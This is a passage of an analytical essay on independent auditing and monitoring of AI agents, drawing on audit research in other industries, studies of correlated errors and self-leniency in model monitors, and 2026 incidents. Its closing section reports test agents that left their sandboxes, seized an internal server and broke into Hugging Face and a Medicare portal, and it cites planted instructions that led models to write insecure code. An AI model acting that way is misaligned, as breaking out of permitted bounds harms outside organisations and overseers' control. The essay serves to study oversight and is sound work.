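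Fathom, which supports IVOs and sponsored SB 813, replies that the licence should come with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. It wants the government to decide what counts as safe, so that IVOs can't compete by lowering their standards, and it wants IVOs to test the models themselves instead of confirming that the paperwork is in order. It accepts part of the criticism, because it thinks a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risks.

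These rules would help, but the state can withdraw a lenient auditor's licence only if it notices the leniency. Until something goes wrong, a weak audit of a risky company can look much like a thorough audit of a safe one. A better reply is pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. Both are part of Anthropic's framework, according to Fathom. If providers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, an auditor could give a provider an unfavourable report without losing its next job.

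Insurance and audits also work well together. An insurer has to assess a provider's risk before setting a price, but CSIS says insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. CSIS recommends both collecting that data and licensing IVOs. An insurer could choose and pay the auditor, which would answer the essay's main objection, though the provider would presumably bear the cost through its premium.

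### Demand from buyers and insurers

Customers could make audits a condition of buying. A useful contract clause would specify the level of assurance, require the audit to cover the model that the agent actually runs on, and require the provider to disclose when a change has made the findings out of date. A single manufacturer has little hope of getting this from OpenAI and little reason to try, since it would benefit just as much if a bank negotiated the audit instead. Very large customers are in a better position, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to put audit requirements in their own purchasing rules, especially for health and defense.

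Insurers could put pressure on model providers through the companies that use agents. The manufacturer's insurer might charge less if an auditor had examined the model behind its invoice agent, which would give the manufacturer a reason to prefer a provider whose model had been audited. For now, some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

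Both kinds of demand exist, but they have mostly affected the companies that use AI. CIO Dive reports that many enterprises already have outside firms audit their AI systems voluntarily. HSB, a division of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small and medium businesses in March, according to AI Central. It covers bodily injury, advertising injury and property damage, such as water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide. A payment to a fraudster doesn't obviously fit any of those categories. There is little sign yet that a buyer or an insurer has made a provider accept an audit at AAL-2 or above. The largest providers have agreed to hire external auditors, but they did so under the White House Accord.

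## Evidence from other industries on whether independent checks are more honest

People who argue for independent monitors or outside auditors assume that a checker with no stake in the product will report more truthfully. There is little direct evidence on this for AI agents, but researchers have studied it in factories, bond markets and company accounts. In those settings, honest reporting seems to depend heavily on who chooses the checker, who pays, and whether anyone reviews the checker's work.

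### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting factories to have an outside firm measure their emissions and report to the regulator each year. The factory hires and pays the firm. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

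Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically have cost around $800 to do properly, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

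- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the engineers would check.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

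The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

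Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. Since the same firms did both kinds of audit, the more honest reporting didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in waste water. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's habit of mostly keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit. An honest report gave a factory little reason to pollute less unless the regulator was likely to act on it.

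This trial compared outside auditors whom the factory chose and paid, as under the old system, with outside auditors whom it didn't. It therefore didn't test whether outsiders are more honest than insiders.

The experiment also tested all four changes together, so we can't be certain which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody re-checks can take a higher fee and still invent the figures, and one who depends on the factory for next year's work still gains from a reputation for leniency. The new system didn't end false reporting. 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

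### Who pays for a bond rating

Gujarat's auditors worked with very little supervision, and large, well-known firms might do better. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are one way to test this. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, then made the same switch.

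*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies.

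The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but in 1974 it saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided that it had been too strict, it would presumably have raised other ratings too.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. This suggests that the better ratings weren't justified, and gives some support for making companies change their checkers from time to time.

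On the other side, Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, which shows that the agencies ranked them roughly correctly. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. The same could happen with audits of AI models. A manufacturer choosing between two models might need only the ranking, but one deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices unsupervised needs to know how often it will make mistakes.

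Charging investors doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This is probably because regulations make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they also benefit from generous ratings. Ownership may matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments.

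A manufacturer that buys a monitor for its invoice agent is in much the same position as an investor who pays for a rating. It loses money if the monitor misses a forged invoice, so it has good reason to want accurate results. If it shows those results to its insurer to get a lower premium, however, it also gains from flattering ones. A model provider that hires its own auditor under the White House Accord is in the same position as a bond issuer that pays for its own rating from the start.

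### Enron and the consulting fees

Enron, an American energy company, kept large debts out of its published accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing arrangements it had helped design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping clients satisfied.

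Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling nine broad types of other services to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and punish auditors, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors rather than its managers. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies also continued to pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that the Oversight Board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of careless audits and box-ticking.

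The evidence for banning consulting work is weaker than the Enron story suggests. Researchers often look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. These warnings make it harder for a company to raise money, so an auditor who wants to please the company should give fewer of them. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that the warnings had no significant link to consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They argue that auditors have more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they gain from pleasing one client.

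Later research is mixed. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 studies and found no clear evidence that consulting makes audits worse, although it does make people trust the audits less. Of the 14 studies it lists on auditors' formal reservations about a company's accounts, six linked higher consulting fees to worse audits and six found no effect. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, which pools the results of many studies, did find that higher fees went with poorer financial reporting, including fewer going-concern warnings, but the correlation was very weak (0.02).

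These results don't contradict those from Gujarat. Researchers in the fee studies mostly compared auditors whom clients had chosen and paid, to see whether extra consulting income made them more lenient. Those comparisons can't show how the same auditors would have behaved if somebody else had hired them. The researchers couldn't measure the truth directly, as the engineers in Gujarat could, so they relied on signs such as going-concern warnings. Consulting can also improve an audit by teaching the auditor how the client's business works.

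This is mildly reassuring about a monitor supplier such as Apollo Research, which also does research with Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank or insurer that has to rely on the supplier's findings may still trust them less because of those ties, even if the findings are accurate.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the US, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The engineers who design a plane know it best, and a government agency struggles to match what private companies pay them. Commercial flying in rich countries has an exceptional safety record, so delegation is not always reckless. Model providers similarly argue that they know their own models best.

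In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing was by then certifying 96% of the plane's parts itself. Some of its employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to the schedule often overruled experts who objected. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

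The Boeing case exposes a weakness in the argument that model providers should oversee agents because they know them best. Boeing had people who understood the plane and were worried about it, but they worked for managers who wanted it finished. A model provider's engineers might likewise be the first to find a dangerous fault in an agent and still be overruled about releasing it. One disaster can't show how outside inspectors would have done, though, and inspectors with too little technical expertise might have approved whatever Boeing submitted.

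Self-certification can work better than it does under the White House Accord. In the European Union, makers of many products, including radio equipment, declare that their own products meet the safety rules. They have to test them against common standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility for any harm the products cause. Government inspectors spot-check products and can order recalls, and an accredited outside body must review riskier products. The Accord has neither a common testing method nor penalties, so its signatories face much less pressure to be accurate.

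Separation inside a company may also help. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one rating agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. So the internal checking teams that the accord requires could be useful, provided they don't report to the people responsible for sales.

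### Changing who chooses and pays

The obvious remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In a version of the Gujarat system for model providers, all the large providers might pay into a fund. A regulator or industry body would pick an auditor at random from a qualified list and pay it a fixed fee. A second team would then repeat some of the tests, and auditors whose results were confirmed would earn more.

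Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and the businesses that use AI in high-risk work, but don't recommend any one because there is so little evidence about which works. The results from Gujarat do suggest, however, that independent verification organisations would report more truthfully if the developers they assess neither chose nor paid them.

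Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at organisations that specialise in testing frontier models for safety. Few would be qualified for any given audit, and some would have ties to the provider. An auditor also needs time to learn how a provider's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex, but Mählmann's results are a reason to limit how long the relationship lasts. A non-renewable term of perhaps three years would be a reasonable compromise.

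Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the new auditing system at $1,300 per factory, including the cost of reducing pollution, and the benefits at $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI audits.

### How far the comparison with auditing goes

A financial auditor has several advantages over someone who checks an AI agent or its model.

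| | Financial audit | AI agents and models |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Detailed accounting rules | Assessors often choose their own tests and pass marks |
| Evidence | A ledger that the auditor can compare with bank statements | Similar records for payments, but much poorer ones for why the model acted |
| Sampling | Established methods, usually applied to controls that change slowly | An update can change the agent between one sample and the next |
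| Speed | A yearly opinion is often soon enough | An agent can send many payments before anyone looks |
| Liability | Clients and investors have long sued careless auditors | Little experience of lawsuits against AI auditors |

Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model while outsiders are testing it, which invalidates the earlier results, and switch to weaker versions without telling the testers when servers are overloaded. Even an honest auditor's findings may therefore describe a model that customers no longer use.

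The main lesson from Gujarat still applies despite these differences, because it concerns firms that want repeat business. The pressure to please clients may be even stronger in AI. Accountants can at least expect the law to make their clients hire an auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside AI testers usually need a provider's cooperation to get access to its next model, so they may feel pressure to soften their criticism.

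Re-checking should also work well for the invoice agent. Factory smoke disperses, so the engineers had to take new measurements and assume that conditions hadn't changed much. An invoice, a delivery note and a supplier's phone number are still available a month later, so a bookkeeper can use them to check whether the agent made the right payment and whether the monitor should have stopped it. The manufacturer could tie part of the monitor supplier's fee to the results, as the Gujarat trial did with its auditors. A broad claim that a model is safe is much harder to re-check.

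Unlike a human auditor, monitoring software has no client to please. If its supplier is too lenient, the leniency is in the product's settings or the underlying model, and a customer can look for it by running the same set of forged invoices through several monitors. Detecting a pattern of leniency in a human auditor might take years of reports.

Other findings apply less well to AI. There is no reason to expect the Gujarat system to cut false reports about AI by the same 80%. The reassuring studies of consulting fees are also a poor guide. DeFond and colleagues credit lawsuits and reputation with keeping auditors honest, and AI auditors have had little time to face lawsuits or build reputations. A yearly audit also cannot replace limits on the agent's login, because the agent can move money out of the account in seconds.

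All of this evidence concerns whether checkers report what they find. An honest auditor in Gujarat needed only to take the measurement and write it down. But a monitor from a supplier with no conflict of interest could still approve a forged invoice because it misreads the document in the same way as the agent.

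## Whether a monitor from the same maker shares the agent's errors

Suppose OpenAI supplies both the model behind the manufacturer's invoice agent and the monitor that checks the agent's payments. Apart from the conflict of interest, this arrangement raises two technical objections that would apply even if everyone at OpenAI were honest. The monitor may share the agent's errors, and a model may judge its own work too leniently.

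Buying the monitor from another company may not help with either problem if that monitor also runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI could run its own monitor on a rival's model, which might reduce the technical problems but would leave the conflict of interest.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose two monitors check every payment, and a forged invoice gets paid only if both miss it. Call the shares of forged invoices that they miss m1 and m2, and the correlation between their misses r. If r is 0, the monitors miss the same invoice only as often as chance would give. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same invoices. Then:

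Share missed by both = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

The first part, m1·m2, is how often both would miss an invoice by chance. The rest is the extra that comes from failing together.

If two monitors each miss 10% of forged invoices, either one alone would let 100 out of 1,000 through. If their errors were independent, the second monitor would catch 90 of the 100 that the first one missed, leaving 10. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor would still be useful, but it would catch only 45, leaving 55.

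The same formula works for an agent and a single monitor. In that case, m1 is the share of forged invoices that the agent tries to pay, and m2 is the share that the monitor would approve.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have mostly studied shared errors with exam questions, because the right answers are known. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing would have given 13% and 33%.

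Having the same maker increased the overlap a little. Two models from one company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the second leaderboard, where a pair agreed about 5 points more often if one of its models was a standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. Because buyers tend to want accurate models, those who change supplier to avoid shared errors may still encounter them.

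Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different makers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.56.

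Hossain and colleagues also tested three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation was 0.40 between two Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different makers. By the formula, if each monitor misses 10% of forged invoices, both would miss 4.6% if they came from the same maker and 4.8% if they came from different makers. On these figures, switching from one leading maker to another would not help the manufacturer catch more forged invoices.

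The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 0.07. If each missed 10% of cases, they would both miss the same 1.6%. But a small model would probably miss more than 10%, since the ones in this study picked the better answer only about two-thirds of the time.

Leading models fail together partly because some cases are hard for all of them. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for how difficult each pair was for the other leading models, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.28. But the manufacturer loses the money whatever the reason for the shared failure.

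The maker may still matter, because Gemini was the only family in which several leading models were compared, and it may be unusual. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the severity of faults in 2,904 records of coding agents' work. Apollo then checked whether the models' scores tended to be too high or too low on the same records. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, but the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Two monitors that run on Claude might therefore share more errors than the Gemini results suggest.

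Some direct evidence also supports using a model from a different family to check an answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), one model solved a problem and another judged whether the answer was right, which is closer to the relationship between an agent and its monitor. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general knowledge. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the solver. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

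One possible reason is that strong models already check their work as they go, so asking the same model to check again may add little. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The study tested only open-weight models, so its results may not apply to Claude or GPT. It also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so models from different families sometimes had the same maker.

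These studies suggest that using a monitor model from a different maker helps somewhat, but far less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Nadella's advice not to rely on a single model is still sensible, but adding more models has limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones would have. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those questions were ambiguous even to people, but a company would still be wrong to treat unanimous approval as near-certainty.

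### Does a model go easy on its own work?

The worry about leniency dates back to at least 2024, when researchers showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Later results are more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude models tended to score answers from their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral models didn't.

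In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no clear bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most, although the 2025 study had found that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own. The two studies used different methods, but it seems a buyer can't tell from the maker's name whether a model will be lenient towards its own answers.

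A model can also favour answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models. No model judged its own text, but some judged text from another model in their family. Models supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than models from other families supported those same answers. Much of this may be because models could predict their own family's text more easily. Adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

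The same study found that the models changed their choice 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. This unreliability had nothing to do with model family, and it is a larger problem than a few points of favouritism.

All of these studies asked models to grade or choose between pieces of text, whereas a monitor has to decide whether an action is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. Each model rated actions either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where it had just produced them.

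Models were more lenient when they reviewed code in the same conversation in which they had written it. In one experiment, they wrote insecure code after reading instructions that the researchers had planted in the files. In one set-up, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when asked to review it directly after writing it. In another experiment, a model given one piece of working code and one piece of faulty code rated the working code higher 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated the code in the same reply that produced it.

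Whether the code appeared as part of the model's own earlier output mattered, but telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. A fairly simple remedy may therefore be to show the monitor each action in a new conversation. OpenAI could do this for the invoice agent without changing the monitor's model. It would cost a little more, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the agent has already done.

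Ordinary tests can miss this bias. Khullar and colleagues found it was much weaker when a model judged actions produced by another model or a person, and developers often test monitors on stored examples of that kind. A monitor could do very well in such a test and worse when checking its own model's actions. The manufacturer should ask whether the supplier tested the monitor on actions the monitor's own model had just taken.

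For the invoice agent, shared errors are probably a bigger problem than leniency. A careful designer can remove most of the leniency, but starting a new conversation won't help a monitor recognise a forgery that its model can't detect.

### Most alerts are false

A monitor can also flag harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions will flag 9. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, that adds about 100 false alarms. Staff then have about 109 alerts to review, and only about one in twelve is real.

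A second monitor of the same quality can make this better or worse, depending on how the company combines the two. The table uses the same figures and assumes that any correlation is the same for misses and false alarms.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 100 | 109 |
| Either monitor can raise an alert, independent errors | 9.9 | 199 | 209 |
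| Either monitor can raise an alert, correlation of 0.5 | 9.5 | 149 | 159 |
| Both monitors must agree, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Both monitors must agree, correlation of 0.5 | 8.6 | 50 | 59 |

If either monitor can raise an alert, an independent second monitor adds 100 alerts and catches less than one more harmful action on average. Whether that's worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed action, so it may well be for a $500,000 payment but not for a $50 one.

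Requiring both monitors to agree greatly reduces alerts, but it also misses more harmful actions. Apollo's Watcher works partly this way, because its stronger model reviews only what its cheaper one passes on. Independence is particularly useful here because monitors with shared quirks will quite often flag the same harmless payment, which rarely happens when their quirks are unrelated.

A company with many monitors could also take a majority vote, but this works badly when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it. Letting any one monitor hold a payment would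 prevent this but cause many more false alarms.

Accuracy is also a poor way to compare monitors when harms are rare. *AutoRAS* (2026) reports that four models from three makers were 94.9% to 96.6% accurate when they classified failures in 100 records of AI systems at work, which suggests that the maker made little difference to the results. But a monitor that wrongly flagged 4% of the invoice agent's harmless actions would raise about 400 false alarms, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. A buyer should ask separately for the share of harmful actions missed and the share of harmless actions flagged.

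Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using a monitor to rank an agent's work for human review when failures are rare, because most of the monitor's alerts will then be false. The accounts-payable staff could start with the most suspicious payments and check as many as they had time for. This works for payments that can wait until the end of the day, but not for ones that must go out within seconds.

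### Does quality matter more than origin?

Apollo's comparison suggests that a monitor's size matters more than its maker, at least when a company is choosing a single monitor. Apollo measured how closely each model's ranking of the records matched a reference ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 0.90. With extended reasoning switched off, it scored 0.89, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same maker, scored only 0.69. Small models from Google and OpenAI scored about the same as Haiku, at 0.67 and 0.72.

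Combining models from different makers helped much less than choosing a good model. Averaging the scores of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised the result from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Running the same model several times usually helped less than adding a different one, because repetition averages out random errors but not the model's consistent biases.

Mixing models is more attractive for a company that can't afford the best one. Apollo Research found that the average of two cheap models often beat one expensive model. It recommends a pair from Google and OpenAI that cost about 4 cents per record, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8.

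These results need some caution. AI models produced the reference scores, so a monitor did well by agreeing with other models, though Apollo's staff also checked a sample by hand. Apollo chose the best combinations using the same records it scored them on, which tends to inflate their scores. It also sells Watcher, so it has a commercial interest. Most importantly for the invoice agent, Apollo didn't report whether a monitor did worse when the agent it was monitoring ran on a model from the same maker.

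*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models as monitors, also supports the point about quality. It found large differences in false alarms between models, and one small Qwen3 model missed far more misbehaviour than a version of the same size that reasons before it answers. Both models have the same maker, so a buyer could not have predicted this difference from the maker's name alone.

The formula shows how a monitor's quality and origin trade off. In an invented example, an agent tries to pay 10% of forged invoices. A good monitor from the same maker misses 5% of all forged invoices, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's. A weaker monitor from another maker misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1. About 3.8% of forged invoices would get past both the agent and the same-maker monitor, compared with 4.4% for the agent and the outside monitor. The same-maker monitor is therefore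 slightly better, but if the outside monitor missed 20% instead of 30%, its figure would fall to 3.2% and it would be the better choice.

A different kind of check may add more than a model from a different maker. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a monitor that doesn't use a language model with one that runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that they failed on different classes of fault. For the manufacturer, a rule that compares an invoice with the order and delivery records doesn't depend on how a model reads a PDF, and neither does a phone call to the supplier.

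The manufacturer can also measure the overlap itself. It could give the agent 200 forged invoices in a test copy of its accounting system, and separately ask the monitor to approve a payment for each one. Suppose the agent tries to pay 20, the monitor approves 20, and 8 invoices are on both lists. If their errors were unrelated, only about 2 invoices would be on both, so the agent and the monitor share a good many errors. Another maker's monitor that approved only 3 of the agent's 20 would look like the better choice. With numbers this small, though, the difference could be luck, so the manufacturer should test more invoices before switching, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

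## What the incidents of 2026 show about self-reporting

A monitor that catches a model's mistake protects outsiders only if the company running the monitor tells them. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well model providers do this. In each one, an AI agent entered an organisation's computer systems without the organisation's consent, and the provider held most of the records of what the agent had done.

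Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability. Providers run such tests before releasing a model, with some safeguards switched off, to find out the worst it could do. The agents were supposed to attack only made-up targets, but some reached real ones.

- In July, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, they obtained login credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.
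- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that dated back to April.
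- In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security, ran that test and also worked on the ones at Anthropic.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the provider told those affected | When the public heard | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
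| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 20 July, a week after the attack ended | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI, then outside researchers for part of it |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, 12 weeks later | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister | OpenAI, then the Australian agency that runs the portal |
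| Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July, three to four months after the earliest case | 30 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular's help |
| Google's test, May | Google or Irregular, in July | Google gave no date | 18 September, after a press report | Google and Irregular |

(It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent entered the Medicare portal. The later Medicare dates are Australian ones.)

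### Who noticed first

Hugging Face caught the July attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts picked up the intrusion. The company removed the intruders, called in law enforcement and told the public before it knew whose agents they were.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier, as its technical report of 26 August shows:

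- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and tightened the rules, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

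OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

The security tools worked on 27 June and 5 July, but people had trouble interpreting the alerts. An independent monitor that sent its alerts to the same staff might therefore have changed nothing. An outsider with the power to halt the tests might have helped, but could also have decided that they were safe to continue.

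The other three cases came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. OpenAI searched billions of runs and found the Medicare break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that this search began after the events of July. Both companies had therefore held the evidence for weeks or months before they had a reason to look for it.

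This weakens the claim that providers notice their own failures promptly, but most of the organisations whose systems the agents entered did no better. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, hadn't noticed anything, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. All three might never have found out if the providers hadn't searched.

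Only the provider can search every run of a model, which is a strong reason to keep providers involved in oversight. A company can also detect an intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI security tools. A kitchen unit manufacturer, for example, is probably less well prepared.

### How long the providers took to tell people

The delay before a warning is the time a provider takes to detect an incident plus the time it then takes to tell those affected. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to detect its earliest incident but only three days to send notices. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in and then at least four more to report it.

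On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had saved, and contacted the company the same day so that it could cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the attack.

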